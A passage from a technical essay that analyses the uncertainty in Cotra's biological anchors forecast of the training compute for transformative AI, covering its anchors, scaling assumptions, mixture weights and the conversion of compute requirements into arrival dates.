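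Real training would mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data has a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 subjective minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. The averages differ so much because about 13% of the data has the longest horizon when q is 0.2, but only about one part in two million does when q is 0.8. Nobody has good evidence about which value of q is closer to the truth.

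Cotra split the range into three equal parts on the logarithmic scale and built one neural network anchor on each.

| Anchor | Range of H | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds (about 1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours |
| Long horizon | 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 seconds (about 32 years) | 1 year |

She writes that the long range starts at 8.8 hours, but this is almost certainly a slip. She also says that each range spans 3 OOMs and that the long one has a median of about a year, and both are true only if the long range starts at a million seconds. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* also gives that starting point.

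Within each range, H is log-uniform, so it has a spread of 0.87 OOMs. A single log-uniform range from one second to 32 years would have a spread of 2.6 OOMs. Splitting that range into three moves the rest of the uncertainty about the horizon's length out of the individual anchors and into the weights Cotra gives them.

The formula also assumes that compute is proportional to H. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), which measured how much experience models need to learn by trial and error, finds that the amount of data needed is the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. If the two parts were equal at a horizon of 100 seconds, lengthening the horizon from 1 second to 1,000 would multiply the data by about 11, not 1,000. A fixed part of that size would make the short-horizon estimate higher and narrower but would barely affect the long-horizon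 one.

### How much data a larger model needs

K and α convert a model's parameter count into the number of data points needed to train it. With α = 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as much data. Cotra gave each constant a probability distribution based on theory and on the data used to train existing models.

She works through one numerical example, a model that can learn to play a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one subjective hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with at least 3e9 parameters, that runs on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. She gets 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million, so she is not surprised that nobody had done it. The printed calculation uses 1e11 for the number of parameters as well as for the speed, which would give 4e26 FLOP. But 2e25 is correct for 3e9 parameters, so the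 mistake seems to be only in the written formula.

K and α must be drawn together because any plausible pair has to agree with what developers know about roughly how much data existing models use. A higher α makes the line steeper, so it needs a lower K to pass through the same point. The table shows how the estimate for 3e14 parameters changes with α in two cases. In the first, the line always passes through 1e12 data points at 1e11 parameters, which is close to the size of the largest language models in 2020. In the second, K stays at 1,700.

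| α | K that fits existing models | Data points at 3e14 parameters | Data points at 3e14 parameters if K stays at 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21,000 | 3e14 | 2e13 |
| 0.8 | 1,700 | 7e14 | 7e14 |
| 0.9 | 135 | 1.5e15 | 2e16 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 3e15 | 5e17 |

An error of 0.1 in α changes the result by 0.35 OOMs if the line is held fixed at 1e11 parameters, because 3e14 is 3.5 OOMs away. If K is held fixed instead, the same error changes the result by 1.45 OOMs, because K is the number of data points for a model with one parameter, and 3e14 is 14.5 OOMs away from that. If the standard deviation of α is 0.2, α contributes 0.7 OOMs to the spread of the compute requirement in the first case and 2.9 in the second. With K at 1,700 and α at 1.0, the formula implies that a model with 1e11 parameters needs 1.7e14 data points, hundreds of times as many as GPT-3 used.

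Cotra seems to have made the line pass through the same point, near the size of existing models, whatever the value of α. She writes that uncertainty about α matters less for the genome anchor because the genome has about as many bytes as existing models have parameters. This explanation only works if the lines for different values of α meet near that size. If K were fixed instead, they would meet at a model with one parameter, and the size of existing models would be irrelevant.

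Making the line pass through a particular point still leaves uncertainty about which point to use. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but Cotra's central values imply about six times as many tokens for a model that size. The reinforcement learning study also found that the coefficient, which plays the same role as K, differs by orders of magnitude between environments. It found that Cotra's method is particularly sensitive to the exponent as well.

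In March 2022, DeepMind published evidence that α should be 1 for language models. Its researchers trained over 400 of them and found that the most efficient use of compute is to double the data whenever the number of parameters doubles. Jacob Hilton commented on nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. The factor of ten is 100,000 raised to the power 0.2, the difference between the two exponents. For Cotra's median model, about 1,800 times larger than GPT-3, the factor is about 4.5. Hilton's calculation assumes that both exponents give the same compute for current models. If K were held fixed instead, the factor for the median model would be nearly 800.

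nostalgebraist replied that the result matters less than it seems, because Cotra's distribution for α was already broad and had considerable weight on 1 and above. They also pointed out something odd about the method. The DeepMind result means that developers can get better performance from the same compute, so it should bring advanced AI closer. But Cotra's forecast moves later, because P is fixed by the comparison with the brain, and the model now needs more data for the same P. Cotra deals with improving algorithms in a separate step, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts that progress at about 200% a year, against about 30% in her forecast.

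### Why F counts twice

F affects the compute requirement directly, because a faster model costs more to run for each subjective second. It also affects it through P, because a faster model has more parameters and so needs more data. Cotra notes that her distribution for F "essentially impacts the training FLOP distribution twice". Since P is F divided by about 30, the formula becomes

log R = (1 + α) log F + log H + log K − 1.5α

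where R is the compute requirement. With α at 0.8, the requirement grows as F to the power 1.8, so an error of one OOM in F becomes an error of 1.8 OOMs in the requirement. Cotra rounds this to about 2.

The effect depends on whether P moves with F in the simulation. Giving them distributions of the same shape doesn't make them move together, because the simulation could still draw a fast model with few parameters. The table shows the difference for spreads in F of one OOM and of the 2.2 OOMs estimated above. K and α are fixed, and independent spreads combine by adding their variances.

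| | F spread of 1 OOM | F spread of 2.2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| F and P drawn independently | 1.28 | 2.8 |
| F and P move together | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Independent, with H added | 1.55 | 2.9 |
| Together, with H added | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Cotra's remark only makes sense if parameter count and FLOP per subjective second are correlated, which is also the more sensible assumption. The ratio of computation to parameters is fairly stable within each type of network, and someone who learned that the brain does ten times more computation than they thought would expect a transformative model to need more of both. Sampling the two independently would cut the spread by about a quarter without any new evidence.

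Part 3 of the report doesn't give the spread of the neural network anchors, but one of its figures lets us estimate it. Cotra later removed the probability that her anchors gave to very small amounts of compute, reasoning that if so little were enough, a company would already have built the system. She removed everything below 1e23 FLOP and a share of the probability between 1e23 and 1e27 that shrank steadily to zero, which took away about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. A bell curve centred on her median of 1e31 would lose that much if its spread were about 4.5 OOMs, which gives a 90% interval of nearly 15 OOMs. F and H together give a spread of 4.0 OOMs, and uncertainty of about 2 OOMs in K and α would raise the combined spread to 4.5.

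So most of the spread comes from the estimate of the model's size. Cotra was most worried about the horizon, but each anchor covers only a third of the possible horizons, which limits how much the horizon adds to the spread.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls models like Cotra's fragile because modest changes to their inputs can shift the forecast by decades. F would have to change by a fairly large amount to do this. An error of one OOM in F moves the requirement by 1.8 OOMs, which is four or five years of growth at the rates Cotra assumed for the near future. At those rates, a twenty-year shift would take an error of about 4.4 OOMs, or two standard deviations. Her growth rates slow later in the century, though, so smaller errors are enough if the requirement is already high.

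### Multiplying the central values

Multiplying the medians of the inputs is a simple check on a calculation like this. If the logarithm of every input is symmetrically distributed, the median of the product should be close to the product of the medians. For the medium horizon, 1e16 FLOP per subjective second × 3.2e4 seconds × 6.8e14 data points gives 2e35 FLOP. Here is how the products compare with the published medians.

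| Anchor | Product of the central values | Cotra's median | Median listed by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Medium horizon | 2e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 2e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 |

The products are higher than Cotra's medians by factors of about 20, 7 and 2. Part 3 of the report doesn't explain the difference. The factors are probably uneven because of rounding. The three anchors differ only in H, whose median rises by 3 OOMs each time, so the anchors' medians should also be 3 OOMs apart. Cotra's are 3.5 OOMs apart and Epoch AI's are 2.5 OOMs apart. Both lists could be rounded versions of about 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, in which case the products would be about 7 times too high for every anchor.

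A factor of 7 is small compared with a spread of 4.5 OOMs, but it matters for the forecast date because affordable compute takes about two years to grow that much.

### The genome anchor

The genome anchor keeps F, K and α but replaces the number of parameters. Evolution searched through genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain and are much smaller than the brain itself. If developers could do something similar, they might need only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. Cotra assumes a long horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years because animals had to grow up and reproduce for evolution to work.

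With 7.5e8 parameters, the central values imply about 2e10 data points, compared with 7e14 for the neural network anchors. Multiplying the factors gives 4e34 FLOP, again above Cotra's median of 3e33. Even with horizons of several years, the genome anchor requires less compute than the long-horizon neural network anchor because it needs far fewer data points.

Cotra says the distribution is also narrower, mainly because she treats the number of bytes in the genome as known, whereas the brain's speed is uncertain. She still allows 3 OOMs on either side for how the model might differ from the genome, to match the margin she used for the brain. The other reason is that an error in α matters less. A model with 7.5e8 parameters is about 2 OOMs smaller than the point where the lines meet in the table above, so an error of 0.1 in α changes the result by only 0.2 OOMs. If α is higher than she thinks,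 the genome anchor needs less data, whereas the neural network anchors need more.

The formula shows that a third effect is probably larger than either. In the genome anchor, P comes from the genome, so it no longer moves with F, and F counts only once. If F has a spread of 2.2 OOMs, P has a spread of 1.8, and the two are independent, the genome anchor's spread is about 2.7 OOMs before adding uncertainty in K and α, compared with 4.0 for the neural network anchors. If F and P kept their spreads from the neural network anchors but varied independently, the spread would be 2.9. The narrower distributions for P and H account for the remaining 0.2. Cotra's first reason includes part of this effect, since errors in the brain estimate do not affect a parameter count taken from the genome.

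The genome anchor's narrower distribution doesn't make it more reliable. Cotra doubts that developers could build a model like this, because it would do more than ten million FLOP per parameter per second and ordinary networks do at most about a thousand. She also checks the anchor against the mouse, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined how much data a model needs, a model that learns new video games would cost less than $3 million to train, not $200 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex skills quickly, which she takes as substantial evidence against the anchor.

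She finds another interpretation more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary neural network with a very large number of parameters. Most of the parameters learn from short-horizon data, and the size of the genome could indicate how much long-horizon data the model also needs. The formula gives the same answer under both interpretations, but the second treats the genome as a rough guide to H rather than as a design for the model.

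### How Cotra divided the uncertainty

When Cotra published the draft, a reader commented that they were much less certain than she was about how a neural network compares with a brain, and suggested a standard deviation of 3 to 5 OOMs. Cotra replied that she found it easier to think about the spread of the final compute requirement, because there was "a fair amount of arbitrariness" in how she had divided the uncertainty between the model's size and the scaling behaviour. She had aimed for a spread of roughly 5 OOMs either way in that requirement, on top of the uncertainty in the anchor itself, and then assigned more of that spread to whichever input seemed more uncertain.

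The width of the neural network anchors is therefore partly an input, because Cotra had already decided roughly how wide the answer should be and chose the margins accordingly. This is reasonable, since it avoids the needless width that habitual margins add. But it also means that the simulation isn't independent evidence that the spread is 4.5 OOMs. It mainly shows that the margins are consistent with what she already believed.

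Her belief about the total had some support. She argued that if the true requirement were 10 OOMs higher than her estimate, the AI systems of 2020 should have been nowhere near as capable as fruit flies, and if it were 10 OOMs lower, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Neither seemed right to her. But comparing a language model with a fruit fly is a matter of judgement, and an error of 10 OOMs is about twice as large as the margin she chose. She also confirmed to a reader that the argument assumes her scaling estimates are right and tests whether the model's size could be far off, so it can't show that each is right separately.

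Cotra gave another reason for not widening the distribution for the model's size. A very small model that still follows the normal scaling trend would need about as much compute as a human lifetime, and a very large one would need as much as evolution, and she already has separate anchors for these cases. This makes sense for the forecast as a whole, but the spread of one anchor does not cover all her uncertainty about a model that runs like a brain. Someone who rejected the lifetime and evolution anchors would need to widen the neural network ones.

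How the uncertainty is divided among F, K and α matters because an OOM of uncertainty about F counts 1.8 times and an OOM of uncertainty about K counts once. The division also determines how much new measurements can narrow a forecast. For a neural network anchor with a spread of 4.5 OOMs, the division estimated above makes F account for over three-quarters of the variance, so learning K and α exactly would only reduce the spread to 4.0. If Cotra had instead given F a spread of 1.2 OOMs, covering only her uncertainty about the brain, and put the rest into K and α, the total would still be 4.5, but the same discovery would reduce it to 2.3. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every percentile of the compute requirement and still disagree a lot about how far the DeepMind result should narrow their estimates.

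## Judged estimates combined: lifetime, evolution and the weighted mixture

Cotra's other two anchors each multiply a total amount of computation already done in nature by an inefficiency factor, instead of using the formula. This factor is the computation developers would need with 2020 algorithms divided by the total done in nature.

### The lifetime anchor

A brain does about 1e24 FLOP between birth and age 32. Cotra expected developers to need far more than that to train a model, partly because models learn inefficiently. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft and was not close to transformative. Christiano found that human artefacts cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and training a model is more like manufacturing it than running it. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, language and physics that a model would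 have to learn.

She "somewhat arbitrarily" set the median of the inefficiency factor at 3 OOMs, with a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs and a longer tail on the high side. If the lifetime anchor is right, this gives a 50% chance that a thousand lifetimes of brain computation would be enough. The median requirement is 1e27 FLOP, which rises to 1e28 after she excludes amounts of compute that developers had already reached by 2020.

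### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, about 6e8 years ago. Cotra multiplies three numbers:

- about 1e16 seconds of evolution
- about 1e21 animals alive at any moment
- about 1e4 FLOP/s for each animal

The last two are estimates for nematodes, tiny worms that make up a large share of all animals. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. Together the worms do about 1e25 FLOP/s. Today's 7 billion people do a similar amount, 7e24, but there were far fewer people for most of evolutionary history. The product is 1e41 FLOP, or 1e17 times the computation in one human lifetime.

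Here the inefficiency factor has a median of 0 OOMs, which gives developers equal chances of needing more or less compute than evolution used. Its standard deviation is again about 5 OOMs, but the longer tail is on the low side. Cotra thinks developers could improve on evolution fairly easily. For example, populations were as large as their habitats allowed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. She still left the median at zero, partly as "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she had not counted, such as the work done by cells that came before neurons.

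### Where the width comes from

Cotra doesn't give the spread of the biological products on their own, but her margins allow a rough estimate. For the lifetime anchor, the spread is just her uncertainty about the brain, about 1.2 OOMs. For the evolution anchor, suppose she knows the number of animals and the FLOP/s of each to within one OOM either way. She also includes the same margin of 3 OOMs either way for how well human designs compare with brains. Together, these margins give a spread of about 2 OOMs.

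| Anchor | Spread of the biological product | Spread of the inefficiency factor | Combined spread | Factor's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1.2 | 5 | 5.1 | 95% |
| Evolution | 2.0 | 5 | 5.4 | 86% |

The inefficiency factor determines how wide the lifetime and evolution anchors are, while biology mostly determines where they are centered. Measuring the brain's computation exactly would therefore reduce the spread of the lifetime anchor only from 5.1 orders of magnitude to 5.0.

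The actual spreads may be a little smaller. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, which should move the median of a distribution this wide by about 2 OOMs, but Cotra's rounded medians are only 1 OOM apart. Even if the inefficiency factor had a spread of 3, it would still account for 86% of the lifetime anchor's variance.

The 5 OOMs come from Cotra's "beliefs about algorithmic progress", and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her account of how she formed them. For steady progress, she relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and the best needed 44 times less than AlexNet. That is 1.6 OOMs in seven years. At that rate, 5 OOMs would take about 21 years. Cotra also allowed for breakthroughs, which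 this kind of measurement can't capture, so the study doesn't show that the spread should be 5 OOMs rather than 3 or 7.

Cotra also uses her beliefs about algorithmic progress to decide how quickly the compute requirement falls after 2020. If those beliefs are wrong, she is probably wrong about both the spread of her estimates for the requirement and how quickly it falls. A forecaster who varies only one of these will understate how much the beliefs about progress matter.

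### The cost of the environment

In 2022, Nuño Sempere, who writes about forecasting, objected that Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world they live in. Anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would need to simulate both, just as DeepMind had to simulate the board as well as the player to train AlphaGo, its Go-playing program.

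Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected estimates of this cost.

| Simulated environment | Basis of the estimate | FLOP over evolutionary history |
|---|---|---|
| A world like the video game Minecraft | A gaming computer, running throughout | 5e27 |
| The Earth's atmosphere | A supercomputer used for climate simulation, running throughout | 4e29 or more |
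| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 1 FLOP per atom per second | 1e60 |

The first two are negligible next to 1e41, and the third is 19 OOMs larger. Even the third is probably too low for a simulation at that level of detail, because the compute needed to simulate atoms grows faster than their number. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve. They made little progress, because they could not tell how much land, time or detail evolution needed.

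Their review also covers an estimate by Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. He started from the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, made large deductions for waste, and got 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the energy efficiency of a human brain or body and got upper bounds of 6e40 and 2e40 FLOP. These estimates are upper limits on the computation that could have happened on Earth, but they may not cover the computation needed to simulate the environment, since simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

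Before Sempere raised the issue, Cotra had argued that simulating the environment takes negligible computation for a model trained on text, and that video game engines need roughly as much computation as the models that play them. One reply to Sempere calculated that spreading 4e24 FLOP/s, less than half of what the animals' brains use, over the Earth's surface would give each 10-metre square about 1e12 FLOP/s, or roughly one high-end graphics card. This might be enough for a fairly detailed world, but giving every worm its own graphics card would add about 7 OOMs. Other replies pointed out that Cotra gives the evolution anchor little weight and that developers could save computation elsewhere. Sempere accepted that the anchor matters little to her forecast, but he had found it persuasive as an upper bound, and an unknown amount of extra computation weakens the upper bound more than it weakens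 the forecast.

The objection also shows why a wide distribution doesn't make up for an omitted factor. The total compute is the compute for the brains plus the compute for the environment, so the missing factor is that total divided by the compute for the brains, which is never less than 1. If the environment needs a tenth as much compute as the brains, the factor adds only 0.04 OOMs, but if it needs a million times as much, the factor adds 6. Including the factor therefore moves the centre of the distribution upwards, whereas widening the other factors stretches the distribution in both directions.

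The table below compares two responses, assuming the environment adds 6 OOMs. For simplicity, it treats the evolution anchor as a symmetric bell curve.

| Version | Centre | Spread | Chance of more than 1e47 FLOP | Chance of less than 1e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment left out | 1e41 | 5.4 | 13% | 2% |
| Left out, but spread widened | 1e41 | 10 | 27% | 14% |
| Included | 1e47 | 5.4 | 50% | 0.1% |

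Nearly doubling the spread moves the forecaster's probability above 1e47 only part of the way to the right answer, and no amount of widening would bring it to 50%. Below 1e30, the wider spread makes the error much worse, which matters because the low end of the distribution produces the early dates in a forecast. Cotra's "easy fudge" is the right kind of correction because it moves the centre, but its size is a guess.

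### The weighted mixture

Each anchor gives a full probability distribution for the compute requirement, and these distributions differ enormously. To combine them, Cotra assigned each anchor a probability of correctly describing the minimum compute needed in 2020.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 |
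| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 |
| None of them (more compute needed) | 10% | – |

Epoch AI's guide swaps the short and long horizon weights (15% and 20%), but the weights here are the ones in Cotra's own text.

She set the weights partly by working backwards from totals. She first gave a 90% chance that evolution's amount of compute or less would be enough. One reason was that AlphaStar, with about 1e23 FLOP, used less computation than evolution did in a single second, but could do far more than the first animals with neurons. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough. Of the total, she assigned 65% to the other four anchors that need less compute than evolution, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for evolution. She thought another person could reasonably give a 25% chance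 that none of the anchors would be enough, or lower the 80% to about a third.

In a simulation, the mixture works like this:

1. Draw a whole number from 1 to 100.
2. Use it to choose a hypothesis. Numbers 1 to 5 mean lifetime, 6 to 25 mean short horizon, and so on.
3. Draw a compute requirement from that hypothesis's distribution and ignore the others.
4. Repeat many times.

A product combines factors that all apply at once. For example, the compute needed to train a transformative model depends on its speed, its horizon and the number of training examples. A mixture combines competing hypotheses, and each trial uses only one. Adding an independent factor to a product always increases the spread, but adding a hypothesis to a mixture can reduce it if the new hypothesis is narrow and near the middle of the mixture.

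Forecasters can also pool estimates by averaging them, with more weight on the more precise ones. Suppose two estimates of the same quantity have medians of 1e31 and 1e38, each with a spread of 4.5 orders of magnitude. A mixture with equal weights is centred on 3e34 and has a spread of 5.7. If the estimates were independent measurements whose errors follow bell curves on a log scale, the forecaster should pool them instead, which gives the same centre but a spread of only 3.2. A forecaster who pools assumes that both estimates carry some information about one true value, rather than that one is right and the other irrelevant, as in a mixture.

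In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a 2020 review of Cotra's draft, David Roodman mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach. He preferred a single framework with two levels of training. One is the training of a single network, which corresponds to a person growing up. The other is the search for a good design, which corresponds to evolution, and each step of this search requires a full training run. Instead of choosing between lifetime and evolution, one multiplies the compute of one run by the number of runs. Evolution's total compute is equivalent to 1e17 human lifetimes, so someone with no idea how many runs developers need might use a log-uniform range from 1 to 1e17. That range has a spread of 4.9 OOMs, so a single framework wouldn't necessarily give a narrower answer.

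### Variance within and between the anchors

The variance of a mixture has two parts:

Var(log R) = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − M)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, sᵢ is its spread, mᵢ is the centre of its exponent and M is the weighted average of the centres. The first sum is the average variance within the anchors, and the second is the variance between them. The weights below are Cotra's divided by 0.9, so that the six add up to 100%, and the centres are her medians.

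| Anchor | Rescaled weight | Centre (exponent) | Distance from 34.5 | Contribution to variance between anchors | Estimated spread within anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5.6% | 28.0 | −6.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Short horizon | 22.2% | 31.0 | −3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Genome | 11.1% | 33.5 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Medium horizon | 33.3% | 34.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Long horizon | 16.7% | 38.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
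| Evolution | 11.1% | 41.0 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The contributions between anchors add up to 11.9, a spread of about 3.4 OOMs. Cotra would be this uncertain if every anchor gave one exact number and she only had to choose between them. The figure is slightly too high because the skewed tails of the lifetime and evolution anchors pull their averages towards the middle.

Estimating the spread within each anchor from Cotra's margins gives an average variance of about 20. Adding the variance between anchors, about 12, brings the total to about 32, or a standard deviation of 5.7 OOMs. Nearly two-thirds of the variance is therefore within the anchors. If the mixture were a bell curve, its 90% interval would be about 19 OOMs wide, close to the 22 that Cotra mentioned to Filan. The cut at the low end makes the true spread slightly smaller.

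Even proving which anchor is right would reduce the spread only from 5.7 to about 4.5 on average. Debates about whether training will be more like a human lifetime or more like evolution therefore mostly concern the smaller part of the uncertainty.

Lifetime and evolution together have a sixth of the rescaled weight, but they account for almost 60% of the variance between anchors. Dropping both would reduce the spread between anchors from 3.4 to 2.4 and lower the average exponent only from 34.5 to 34.1. Marius Hobbhahn, whose critique Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, would reduce evolution's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. If the other anchors kept their relative weights, the spread between anchors would fall to 3.0 and the average exponent to 34.0.

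These figures leave out the 10% for "none of them", because nobody knows how much compute that case would need. Cotra drew an arbitrary "dummy distribution" for it on her chart and, when calculating dates, assumed it means no transformative AI this century. Placing it at 1e50 FLOP would raise the total spread from 5.7 to about 7, and placing it at 1e60 would raise it to about 9. The median and lower percentiles would be the same in either case, so they summarize this mixture better than its standard deviation does.

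### The anchors share an estimate

Most of the six anchors depend on the same estimate of the brain's computation, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. The lifetime anchor uses this estimate directly, and the genome and neural network anchors use it through F, the model's speed. The evolution anchor uses a worm instead of a human, but Cotra converts the worm's synapses into FLOP at about the same rate. Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that this one number "affects all of the anchors", and note that the estimates Carlsmith reviewed range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s.

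If each synapse does ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors each rise by one order of magnitude. The neural network anchors rise by 1.8 orders of magnitude, because F counts twice in them. The average exponent of the mixture rises by about 1.6, since no anchor falls to offset these increases.

This kind of shared error would widen a product, but it does not change the spread of a mixture, because each trial uses only one anchor and so does not depend on whether the others are wrong in the same direction. The simulation results therefore do not show that the anchors are related. Pooling the anchors as if they were independent would give a much narrower, incorrect distribution.

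The overlap also makes agreement between anchors weaker evidence that their estimates are right. The genome and medium-horizon anchors have medians within one OOM of each other, but both use the same F, K and α, and in Cotra's numbers the genome anchor's smaller parameter count and longer horizon happen to almost cancel out.

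## Probability theory: from an uncertain requirement to an uncertain date

To turn the mixture into a date, a forecaster compares the requirement with the compute developers can afford, which grows every year. Let r be the exponent of the requirement, c the exponent of the effective compute available to the largest training run today, and g the growth of that compute in OOMs a year. Developers have to close a gap of r − c OOMs, so the wait in years is

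T = (r − c) / g

If the requirement is 1e35 FLOP, 1e23 FLOP is available today and available compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and the wait is 24 years.

If the forecaster knows c and g exactly, all the uncertainty about T comes from r, and the spread of T is the spread of r divided by g. At half an OOM a year, a standard deviation of 4 OOMs in r becomes 8 years in T. The 90% interval for the requirement spans 13 OOMs, a factor of more than ten trillion, while the interval for the date spans 26 years, from 11 to 37 years away. Because compute grows exponentially, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by a fixed number of years, and faster growth shortens that delay. At one OOM a year, the same requirement would give a median wait of 12 years and a standard deviation of 4.

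The value of c is also uncertain. Cotra originally assumed that a developer would get 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and spend $1 billion on the largest run, for a total of 4e26 FLOP. In 2022 she raised the FLOP per dollar to 3.8e18. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists her reasons: the newer reference chip was two to three times more powerful, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices she had used, and training runs were getting about half of a chip's full speed rather than a third. Together these changes add almost one OOM to c, which brings the date forward by about two and a half years at the growth rates she assumed for the near future. An error of this size shifts the median but barely widens the spread, because combining a one-OOM uncertainty about c with a 4-OOM uncertainty about r gives a total of only 4.1 OOM.

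### When growth is uncertain as well

Growth depends on chip prices, budgets and algorithms, and nobody knows how fast each will change over decades. T is then one uncertain quantity divided by another, and such a ratio does not follow a bell curve even if both quantities do.

There is a way around the division. As long as g is positive, the system is affordable by year t exactly when the requirement is no larger than the compute available in that year, that is, when r − gt ≤ c. Epoch AI's forecasting model makes the same comparison year by year. For any fixed t, r − gt is a weighted sum of r and g. If r and g are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, the variance formula for products applies directly, and

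P(T ≤ t) = Φ( (c + m_g t − m_r) / √(s_r² + t² s_g² − 2ρ t s_r s_g) )

Here m_r and s_r are the average and standard deviation of r, m_g and s_g are those of g, and ρ is the correlation between r and g. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1.645) is 5%.

The example below uses m_r = 35, s_r = 4, c = 23, m_g = 0.5 and s_g = 0.15, which are illustrative values and not anyone's forecast. With these values, growth g is negative in about one in 2,300 draws, so the condition that g is positive almost always holds.

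| Assumption about growth | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 24 | Chance by year 40 | 90% interval for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly (0.5) | 4.0% | 50% | 98% | 11 to 37 years |
| Uncertain, ρ = 0 | 5.1% | 50% | 87% | 10 to 54 years |
| Uncertain, ρ = +0.5 | 2.3% | 50% | 93% | 13 to 42 years |
| Uncertain, ρ = −0.5 | 7.8% | 50% | 82% | 8 to 64 years |

By year 10, compute has grown by an average of 5 OOMs, from 1e23 to 1e28, which is 7 OOMs short of the average requirement. The variance of this gap is 18.25 (16 from the requirement and 2.25 from growth), so its standard deviation is 4.27 OOMs. The requirement is affordable by year 10 only if the gap is at least 1.64 standard deviations smaller than average, which has a probability of 5.1%.

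Uncertainty about growth mostly adds late dates. An error in the growth rate builds up every year, contributing 1.5 OOMs by year 10 and 6 by year 40, and exceeds the uncertainty about the requirement after about 27 years. Slow growth delays the date more than fast growth brings it forward. The 12-OOM gap closes in 18 years at 0.65 OOMs a year, six years before the central estimate of 24, but takes 34 years at 0.35, ten years after it.

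The average wait is useless in this model because a bell curve for g gives some probability to growth rates very close to zero, where the wait is extremely long. A simulated average therefore never converges, however many trials the forecaster runs. The median and the other percentiles do converge.

### Why correlation moves the tails but not the median

At year 24 the average compute available equals the average requirement. The bell curve for the difference between them is then centred on zero, with half of it on either side no matter how wide it is. Correlation only changes the width, so the median stays at 24 years.

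In ten years, the centre of the curve is 7 OOMs short of break-even, so the system is affordable only if the outcome falls far above the centre. A wider curve makes that more likely. In forty years, the centre is 8 OOMs past break-even, so the system is unaffordable only if the outcome falls far below the centre, which a wider curve also makes more likely. A negative correlation widens the curve and a positive one narrows it.

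A draw gives an early date only if it has a low requirement, fast growth or both. Low requirements tend to come with fast growth if requirement and growth are negatively correlated, but with slow growth if they are positively correlated, in which case their effects on the date partly cancel.

If the positive correlation is strong enough, an early date is less likely when growth is uncertain than when it is known exactly. In the example, this happens at year 10 when ρ is above 0.19, which is why the 2.3% in the table is below the 4.0% for known growth.

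Correlation leaves the median exactly unchanged only because the bell curves are symmetrical and g is constant over time. If a distribution is skewed or growth slows, correlation can also shift the median, though usually less than it shifts the tails.

### Is the correlation positive or negative?

The case for a positive correlation is that a high requirement may mean 2020 algorithms are very inefficient, which leaves researchers more room to improve them. The requirement with 2020 algorithms is the requirement with the best possible algorithms multiplied by the inefficiency of the 2020 ones, so the argument applies if a forecaster is mainly unsure about the inefficiency. Someone who believes the evolution anchor thinks training would take 1e17 times the computation a human brain does by age 32, while someone who believes the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 thinks it would take 1e4 times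 as much. The brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible in both cases, but the evolution anchor leaves 13 more OOMs of possible improvement.

Comparisons between tasks provide some evidence for this. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, research since 2020 has found that the speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and hard ones. This evidence is only indirect because it compares different tasks, whereas the forecaster needs to know how quickly algorithms would improve on one task if it turned out to be harder than expected.

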